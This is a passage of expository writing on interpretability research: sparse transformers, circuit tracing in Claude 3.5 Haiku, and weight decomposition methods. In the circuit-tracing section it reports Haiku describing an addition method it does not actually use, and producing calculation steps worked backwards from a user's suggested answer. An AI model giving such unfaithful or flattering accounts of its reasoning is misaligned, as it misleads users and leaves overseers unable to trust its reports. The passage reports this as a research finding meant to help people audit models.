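*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the connections inside a language model. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a single unit may take part in many unrelated tasks. The OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept across many units.

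After each training step, their program keeps the largest weights in every layer's tables and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

To see whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing every other part at its average activity. At equal task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing a task's circuit from the sparse model made the model much worse at that task.

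The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Near the start of the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections in the whole network, including these nine.

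Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and uses a high average to indicate nesting. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the whole model close a nested list with too few brackets. They also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

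Knowing the mechanism made it possible to predict the particular mistake and the kind of input that would cause it. This supports decomposition more strongly than the results from the price task that Huang and colleagues studied, where knowing the mechanism helped predict only whether an answer would be wrong. Someone testing this model on longer and longer lists might have found the same mistake, but would have needed a reason to try them.

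Each circuit took a researcher about a day of work, and the others were less tidy. The bracket circuit's components have hundreds of connections to the rest of the model. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the scattered zeros in a sparse model prevent them from working that way. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They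 think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

The researchers suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between the two at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The sparse model is then a kind of surrogate that the researchers can compare with the dense model's internal activity as well as its outputs.

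### Later tests of the sparse models

A small circuit can do a task without showing how the whole model does it. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search for small circuits also found one for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit needed about 30 nodes to exceed 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Searching for a small circuit can apparently produce an ability that the model does not normally use.

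Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit could succeed on these by matching the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same sex, the full model still gave the right answer 81 percent of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Many of the circuits did use that method, and they nearly always failed on the same-sex sentences.

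Drori blames the search for circuits, not the sparse training. The search leaves out most of the model, so its result is a simplification and can fail on new inputs, as the simplified bracket-matching network did. Drori also set the parts outside the circuit to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average activity. Drori thinks averaging may have been more faithful, but it required about 100 nodes just to choose a pronoun. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

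Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They switched off one weight at a time, asked a language model to write a short rule describing when that weight mattered, such as after a verb of speech, and tested the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6 percent in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. A rule for when a weight matters also does not explain what the weight does.

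Sparse models are still limited in size. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights, but kept at least a tenth of them (about 42 million) nonzero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that larger sparse models are still difficult to keep interpretable and still take much more computing to train.

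Adding sparsity to an existing model may take less computation. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained models with up to 7 billion weights so that each position in a text attended to far fewer others. They kept about 0.4 percent of the attention links without making the models worse at predicting text, and the circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. This method makes only the attention links sparse, not all the weights. Other researchers leave the trained network as it is and divide its weights into parts.

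### What each design gave up

All three designs limit the model itself, but they do so at different times and at different costs.

| Design | When people set the limit | What the model can't use | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | Before training, except for the choice of pairs | Most pairs, and any interaction of three or more inputs | No loss of accuracy against collections of trees |
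| Eye-scan system | Before training, when they chose the 15 labels | Anything the tissue map leaves out | No more referral errors, but 877 scans to label by hand |
| Sparse transformer | During training, as they removed weights | Most of its possible connections | 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for the same ability |

The two medical designs lost little accuracy because their restrictions suited the problem. Individual inputs carried most of the information about pneumonia risk, and eye specialists already knew which tissues mattered for a referral. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts a language model needs, so Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections and let the parts form during training.

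Building the limit into the model may change its decisions, unlike fitting a surrogate. If the bank in the earlier loan example used the sum without the interaction as its model, a borrower with a missed payment and small debts would get an accurate explanation but no longer get the loan.

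## One answer traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Leading language models are not built from parts that people can understand, so anyone who wants to explain a model by its parts has to find them after training. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for this called circuit tracing. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released the previous October.

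### The case for looking inside

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, makes one of the best-known arguments for this kind of work. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so nobody can learn what a network does by going through every image or text it might receive. Programmers have the same problem with software, and they solve it by reading the code, which is far shorter than a list of everything the program could do. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour.

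But a line of code such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A programmer who has only the finished program, without its variable names, must divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one represents. Olah concludes that researchers must likewise divide a network's activations into pieces they can understand independently. He argues that considering only realistic inputs wouldn't remove this need, because even these vary in too many ways. For example, any object could enter a photograph from any side.

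Olah's argument shows that people need a short description of the model, but a surrogate is also a short description. The three rules that CORELS produced, for example, apply to every possible defendant. If a description is derived from the weights and the derivation leaves out nothing important, there is reason to expect it to match the model even on inputs that nobody has tried, because the weights determine the output for every input. There is no such reason to expect a surrogate to match. Olah's argument is therefore better support for the claim that people need decomposition for new kinds of input than for the claim that there is no explanation without it.

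Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend a strategy from the life sciences. Biologists break down what an organism does into smaller tasks (decomposition), find the part that performs each task (localisation) and put the parts back together to test their account (recomposition). The paper's main example is a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and his collaborators traced the circuit through five layers and about 50,000 weights, and found that it assembles curves from short lines. They then set another network's weights by hand so that it followed the same procedure, and it responded to the same images in much the same way.

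Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires explaining how the whole system is organised, because nobody can test every input. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a "phone" label on it. Highlighting the label would show what CLIP had used but not why. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and predicts others like it.

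Neither example covers a whole system, however. Kästner and Crook accept that networks may be only partly decomposable, that researchers can find out how far only by trying, and that the work may be too expensive except where the stakes are high. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, defends the same strategy but includes simplification in it. Developers may need the details of a mechanism, while lay people tend to prefer a few weighted factors. Researchers can derive both accounts from a decomposition, and an expert could then check the short one against the parts.

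### Separating features that share units

The usual explanation for why single units make poor parts is superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several units.

Suppose two units represent three features. Feature A adds (1, 0) to their activity, B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−1, −1). An activity of (2, 0) could come from A alone at a strength of 2, or from A at a strength of 3 with B and C at 1 each. If most features are absent most of the time, A alone is the better guess because it involves the fewest active features.

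*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) sets out the theory behind this guess. It treats the activity as a weighted sum of features:

y = Az

where z lists the strengths of the features, A holds the pattern of activity for each one, and y is the activity of the units, which are fewer than the features. If few features are active at a time, a method that looks for such sparse descriptions can recover the original features, though not their order. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers judge the result by how interpretable it is, which is only a proxy for being right.

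Sparse autoencoders apply this idea to real networks. In an early Anthropic study that Rabiza describes, researchers used one to divide a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features for things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human judge found the features much more interpretable than the units. The parts depend partly on how many features the researchers chose to look for, because a larger set showed finer distinctions.

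It is also uncertain whether features are the right parts. The Anthropic researchers hypothesize that they are, but admit that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, warns in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* against relying on a strong version of this hypothesis.

### Building a stand-in for the model

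Besides attention layers, a transformer has MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position in a text. Circuit tracing replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder, which takes a layer's input and predicts its output. Because a transcoder replaces the layer's calculation, while a sparse autoencoder only rewrites the activity at one point in the network, researchers can follow how one feature affects the next.

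Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. In slightly simplified notation:

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ, over every layer k up to l

Here xₖ is the activity that enters layer k, and Eₖ contains the weights that convert this activity into feature strengths, aₖ. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Dₖₗ contains what each feature from layer k adds to the output of layer l, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of layer l. Training adjusts E and D to bring every ŷₗ close to the real output, with a penalty for active features.

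The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each position in a text. Its normalised error, which would be zero for a perfect copy, was 21.7 percent. A transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5 percent.

So far this is a simplification, and not a very accurate one. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next word (or part of a word) as the original in about half of cases. The test excluded cases the original got wrong and the easiest ones, where it was at least 80 percent confident. Frosst and Hinton's tree agreed with its network far more often, but it had only ten digits to choose from.

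To explain one answer, the researchers make the stand-in exact for a single prompt, the text that the model receives. They run the original model on the prompt, record which positions attended to which, and hold that pattern fixed. (They also fix the factors that the model uses to rescale its activity.) They then measure how far the transcoder's output is from the real output at every layer and position, and add the difference back as an error term:

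y = ŷ + error

With these corrections, the parts add up exactly to the original model's output on that prompt, so this step turns the simplification into a decomposition. The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder with no features would match just as well, with the error terms containing everything. Like the leftover term in the shoe example, the error terms absorb whatever the other terms leave out. Nobody can interpret them, and the fixed attention pattern shows which tokens the model attended to but not why.

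### Drawing and shortening the graph

The researchers next draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the answer. One feature's influence on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Because attention is fixed, the influences that reach a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, and pruning keeps only about one in 500. Ameisen and colleagues show how much is left out at different levels of pruning for one prompt, which the model completes with an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that remain in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

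| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is the same trade-off between complexity and fidelity as with surrogates. The researchers then shorten the graph again by grouping features with similar roles. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered. They do this by hand because no automatic method worked well enough. Most readers see the final diagrams that result. The researchers deliberately do not measure how much these diagrams leave out, because they omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

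### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the correct answer, "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

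This graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by changing the activity of Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku answer with something other than a capital.

For the most informative test, the researchers first traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find Haiku's California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A surrogate that matched each city to its state capital from a list would also give Austin for Dallas, but it would have no Texas step to change. The swap is therefore good evidence that Haiku uses such a step on this prompt.

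The swap is weaker evidence about the direct link from Dallas to Austin. In the toy model described earlier, a cross-layer transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The link could be a shortcut in Haiku or one that the transcoder introduced, and the swap doesn't distinguish between them.

The tests also required strong interventions. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers pushed it to a negative multiple of its original strength. They think this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They chose the labels and groups before they saw the results, which guards against fitting the explanation to the outcome, but they usually applied each change at the layers where it had the most effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* would require them to state how severe the changes were, which is important for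 tests that rely on such strong ones.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's addition shows that an explanation can fit every answer and still describe the wrong mechanism. Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got the answer, it gives the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues found a different method in the graph. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed only the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. The two paths combined to give 95. The trace included no carrying step, although one could be hidden in the error terms.

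Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

Haiku answered all the two-digit addition prompts correctly, so the school method has perfect fidelity on them. Someone can safely use it to predict Haiku's sums, but not to decide whether to trust Haiku's descriptions of its own reasoning. Only looking inside the model revealed the difference between the school method and how Haiku adds. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

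In another example, a user asked Haiku to work out five times the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly, and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. The graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by five to get 0.8. When the researchers then changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match it. Anyone who suspected that the working was misleading could have run this second test without looking inside the model, but it would not have shown them the division.

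### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas graph is therefore evidence that the method can work, but it is little help in estimating how often it does.

Attention is a common cause of failure because the method holds it fixed. When asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, and the researchers found features that seem to mark the correct option only after investigating further. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity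 can affect the answer. For instance, Haiku has features that favour declining to answer, and it answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress those features.

Error terms are the other main gap. In one graph from the 18-layer model, about 61 percent of the influence on the answer came from the prompt's words through features, and the other 39 percent came from error terms. The worst cases involve unusual inputs. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd capital letters and misspellings, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal. An overseer would particularly want to understand cases like this. Lim and colleagues' 2026 method for adapting a dictionary to new kinds of input might help, but only if the overseer already has examples of the disguise.

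Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the links in their graphs predict what happens in the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. When they applied the same disturbance to the model and its stand-in, the two changed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. Single links are thus more reliable than the long chains that make a trace appealing.

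Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a safety audit would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, because there is a significant chance that the method missed one. A trace that reveals a problem is more useful, since the researchers can test the finding directly on the model.

The work takes less time than it used to. A trained researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph in an hour or two, but checking it takes longer. Training the transcoder takes far more time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on a single high-end chip for an open model with 9 billion weights. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced software for drawing the graphs on popular open models and said that the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps.

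### From one prompt to another

An attribution graph describes internal steps that researchers can test, but it applies to only one prompt because its error terms and attention pattern are specific to that prompt. A LIME explanation of one refused loan is similarly limited to a single case.

Some of the parts do recur. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku had to predict the year of publication, 1995. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so the last digit again comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected from the feature's role in addition.

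Other parts are narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" after one prompt may be inactive on the next. Labels can also be wrong. From examples of text alone, the researchers at first thought the 6 + 9 feature represented any sum ending in 5. They corrected this by checking the feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, but nobody can check every possible input for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests.

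Pruned graphs can also make related prompts look less alike than they are. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Makou and colleagues found something similar in their copying task, where circuits that looked different could largely substitute for one another.

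Ameisen and colleagues say that a model would ideally be divided into understandable parts whose connections hold for every input. They tried to get closer to this by examining the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. This worked for addition, but elsewhere most connections were hard to interpret, partly because many join features that are never active together and so never affect an answer. Even if these weights were easy to interpret, they would describe the transcoder rather than Haiku, which is one reason to try dividing a model's own weights instead.

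## Trained networks divided by their weights

An engineer who wants to repair a model by hand has to know which weights to change. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method that splits each table of weights in a trained network into many small pieces that add up to the original table. The team, led from the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier developed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), but used them mostly on toy models.

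A network doesn't use all its weights on every input, and the approach relies on this. When a ReLU unit's activation is zero on an input, for instance, the weights leading out of it have no effect on the network's answer. Weights that a network repeatedly uses together may belong to the same mechanism.

The researchers tried VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They divided the 24 tables of weights in its attention and MLP layers, which contain about 28 million weights in total. They did not divide the other weights, which convert words into activity and back.

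### Four demands on the pieces

Each piece has the simplest form that a table of weights can have. It measures how strongly one pattern is present in the incoming activity and adds another pattern to the output in proportion. A table W is then a sum of such pieces and a leftover:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here v is the pattern that a piece responds to, u is the pattern it adds, and Δ is whatever the pieces miss.

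**The pieces must add up to the original weights.** The leftover guarantees this by making up any difference, much as the error terms do in circuit tracing. One of the training losses keeps the leftover small by penalizing the sum of its squared entries. The method also trains the pieces to work without the leftover, which the model should never need.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same table. Take a table that copies two numbers, x and y, without changing them. One way to divide it has a piece for x and a piece for y. Another has a piece for their sum and a piece for their difference:

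(x, y) = ½(x + y) · (1, 1) + ½(x − y) · (1, −1)

Both are exact, so adding up correctly can't settle which is better.

**Each input should need as few pieces as possible.** If one of the two numbers is usually zero, separate pieces for x and y are better, because most inputs then need only one piece. If the two numbers are usually equal, pieces for their sum and difference are better, because the difference is usually zero and the sum is enough. To enforce this, the researchers train a second network that gives every piece an importance, g, at every word position. An importance of 0 means the model can do without the piece there, and 1 means it needs the piece in full. A training loss adds up the importances, each raised to a power, which pushes them towards zero.

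This second network has about 540 million weights, based on the dimensions the researchers list, or eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has to understand the second network, since researchers can use ablation to check whether the model needs a piece. But its size means the method takes a lot of compute.

**The model must work without the unneeded pieces, whichever combination of them is removed.** The researchers multiply each piece by a number, m:

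m = g + (1 − g)r

A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole. For a piece with an importance of 0, r can be anything from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the piece remains. The training loss is the divergence between the model's original probabilities for the next word and its probabilities with the altered pieces, which is zero if they are identical. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers draw some values of r at random and search for others that increase the loss as much as possible, changing r in small steps. This search is the main addition in VPD, since SPD used only random values.

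Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be easier, but that test is too weak. If two pieces push the answer equally hard in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unneeded, even though removing either one alone would change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a sham decomposition with one invented piece for each training text. Each piece reproduces the model's output for its own text, and all the others count as unneeded there. This decomposition would pass the weaker test on every text without describing anything in the model. It fails the stricter test because the pieces for other texts change the output when they are partly left in.

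The stricter test should also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's answer to one text and another set explains its answer to a second, the two sets together should give the right answer to both. Attribution graphs, which each apply to only one prompt, lack this property.

**Each piece must be simple.** Otherwise the whole model could count as a single piece. The form of the pieces already limits what they can do, but the researchers found signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, one when their pattern was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They therefore added a loss for each piece of

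s · log₂(1 + s)

where s is the piece's total importance over a batch of text (again with each importance raised to a power). A piece that the model needs 8 times costs about 25, while two pieces that it needs 4 times each cost about 19 together, so training favours splitting the work.

The full training loss is a weighted sum of five terms. Two of them cover the requirement about removing pieces, one for random combinations and one for harmful ones. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the simplicity term largely by trial and don't claim that any of the five terms is the best choice.

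### Ten thousand pieces

The researchers allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and the trained decomposition used about 10,000 of them. The model needs an average of 205 of these, or about 2 percent, at each word position.

Many pieces have a recognisable role. One matters for conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another for words that place something in time or space, such as "December" and "South". The researchers also gave a language model sets of example texts for a piece and asked it to find the one text in each set that didn't belong. It did about as well with the pieces as with transcoder features, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

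The number of pieces in use depends little on how many the researchers allow. When they varied the limit from half to four times the usual number, the count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different measure of use). Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their available features. In the smaller of two single-layer transcoders, 57 percent of the features had more than one close match in the larger, which suggests that the larger one had split them. The figure for VPD was 2.7 percent.

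VPD also divides the weights that control attention, which circuit tracing leaves unexplained. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own pattern of attention, and researchers usually study them one at a time. In the model's second layer, one head looks mainly at the word just before the current one. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single pair of pieces, one for queries and one for keys, produces this behaviour in that head and in several others, so studying only the most obvious head would have missed part of the mechanism. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing most other query pieces had little effect.

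### How much of the model the pieces recover

The researchers measured how well the model predicted text when they kept different amounts of the decomposition. A loss of 2.71 is equivalent to choosing among about 15 equally likely words or parts of words, and a loss of 3.02 to choosing among about 20.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
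| All the pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. Loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training. The 27 percent figure applies when the unneeded pieces are still partly present. Someone who reads only the needed pieces is studying a model about as good as the original was after 8 to 12 percent of its training.

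For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result of 10 percent for GPT-4 with one layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder. VPD does about as well or better with all the layers replaced, but it was tested on a far smaller model, and the measure is hard to compare across models.

The decomposition holds up less well against a deliberate search for harmful combinations of pieces to remove. The divergence from the original model was 0.8 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every word in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 11. Some ways of removing supposedly unneeded pieces therefore make the model much worse than random guessing, so the decomposition only partly meets its own third requirement.

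Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Many of a network's mechanisms may be idle on a given input but still add a little noise. This noise normally cancels out, but a search could keep only the mechanisms whose noise pushes in one direction. To make this harder, they test each combination of mechanisms on a whole batch of texts at once. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the combinations people are likely to use when they study or edit the model. They don't know whether their own decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single texts to combine into an explanation of the model.

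When the researchers trained both VPD and transcoders to match the model's final output, the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. In an earlier comparison, which replaced all four MLP layers, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. But the researchers had trained only VPD on the final output in that comparison, and had trained the transcoders to match each layer's output.

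These transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some had trained only on clean activity from the original model, and their loss rose by about 3 when they received activity containing the errors of earlier replacement layers. Others had trained with those errors and did badly without them. VPD scored about the same with or without the errors. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to correct one another's errors, which nothing in the original model does. For an overseer, VPD's stability may matter more than the transcoders' small advantage.

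### How the princess lost her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces this prediction needs, again requiring that it hold even when all the other pieces are removed in ways chosen to disrupt it. They found 150 pieces and traced the two strongest routes through them.

One route starts at "princess". Pieces in the first layer respond to this word, female names and other words about women. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost", where another piece makes "her" more likely. Removing this piece from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other route starts at "lost", which the model identifies as a verb that a pronoun might follow.

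The same search without harmful removals found only six pieces, nearly all from these two routes. With only those six, the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the original. They even worked when the researchers changed "princess" to "lady". But some combinations of the other, supposedly unneeded pieces reduced the probability to less than 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they don't include whatever normally suppresses competing answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same fault, because the searches that found them didn't test for harmful combinations.

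The longer list is more faithful but much harder to understand. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces, and even these were incomplete, since harmful removals still lowered the probability to 0.443. The two-route account that a person can follow is a simplification of the decomposition.

For "The prince lost", the researchers found 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt. A short search on the prince prompt again gave six pieces, which were less specific to men than the earlier six were to women. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the prince prompt's six pieces, the model predicted "his". The comparison suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default and female ones only when given a signal. An auditor looking for gender bias could use a finding like this, though it comes from only two prompts.

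The links between the pieces share a weakness with those in circuit tracing. Each link is a single number for how strongly one piece influences another, which holds only for a particular prompt, and nobody could compute the model's output from these numbers. No one has yet worked out how the pieces interact in general.

### Editing the weights by hand

If each piece does one thing, an engineer should be able to change what that piece does without changing the rest of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model complete every emoticon, such as :) or ;), as a surprised face, :o, while still using colons and semicolons normally elsewhere.

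They found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character in other text. They chose one and replaced the pattern it adds to the activity with a pattern that makes the letter "o" more likely. The change worked, but it had some side effects on other text.

They then compared the edit with ordinary fine-tuning, in which they trained a small addition to the same table of weights on examples of the desired behaviour. With 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit on words near an emoticon but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects than the edit on both.

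The comparison is evidence against the claim that people need decomposition to correct a model, at least when they have plenty of examples. But the researchers found those examples by looking for places where the emoticon piece mattered, so fine-tuning also benefited from the decomposition. They suggest manual edits may be more useful when labelled examples are scarce, or when people want to understand exactly what they have changed. They say they picked this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. Other behaviours, such as predicting "her", involve many pieces and may be much harder to edit.

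### Testing whether a classifier divides at all

VPD will produce pieces for any network, whether or not the network has natural parts. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that a network can fail. It applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. The researchers look for one component per class, each using only some of the network's units. The components' combined answer is the class whose component gives the highest score.

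Lee and colleagues require the components together to give the same answers as the original network on borderline inputs, with at most 10 percent disagreement. A network gives every class a score, and an input is borderline if its two highest scores are close. They used the fifth of the inputs with the smallest gaps between these scores. Agreement is easy on clear cases, so an average over all inputs could hide many errors on the difficult ones.

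They also require the components to be distinct. For any two components, they calculate

overlap = units in both / units in either

and allow at most 50 percent. Every component must also be at least 30 percent smaller than the network.

A method can easily meet one of these conditions without the other. Copies of the whole network would agree with it perfectly but would have an overlap of 100 percent. An ordinary pruning method, which removes the weights that seem least important, produced components that disagreed with the network on only 0.97 percent of borderline inputs but had an overlap of 99.4 percent. Components made by choosing units at random would be distinct but would probably give poor answers.

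Lee and colleagues tried to meet both conditions by learning which half of the units each component should keep, without changing any weights. They added training inputs very close to the boundary between two classes. They made each one by altering an input until the network's answer changed, then repeatedly halving the distance between the original and altered versions.

| Network and task | Disagreement on borderline inputs | Largest overlap | Result |
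|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, texts in 14 classes (DBPedia-14) | 5.2% | 36% | Pass |
| BERT, news in 4 classes (AG News) | 21% | 39.5% | Fail |

The researchers used a small version of BERT, an early language model. They also tested two image classifiers of different designs, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, on photographs in ten classes. The division failed for both image classifiers, because the components agreed with the network often enough only when they were nearly identical to each other.

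The 36 percent overlap for DBPedia-14, the one pass, is about what random selection would give. If two components each kept a random half of the units, they would share a quarter of all units and cover three quarters between them, so their overlap would be 33 percent. The components agree with BERT much better than random halves presumably would, but the overlap is no evidence that each class has its own set of units. The worst component disagreed with BERT on 51 percent of its borderline cases, and the combined answer was good only because other components made up for it. Studying that component alone would reveal little about how BERT recognises the class.

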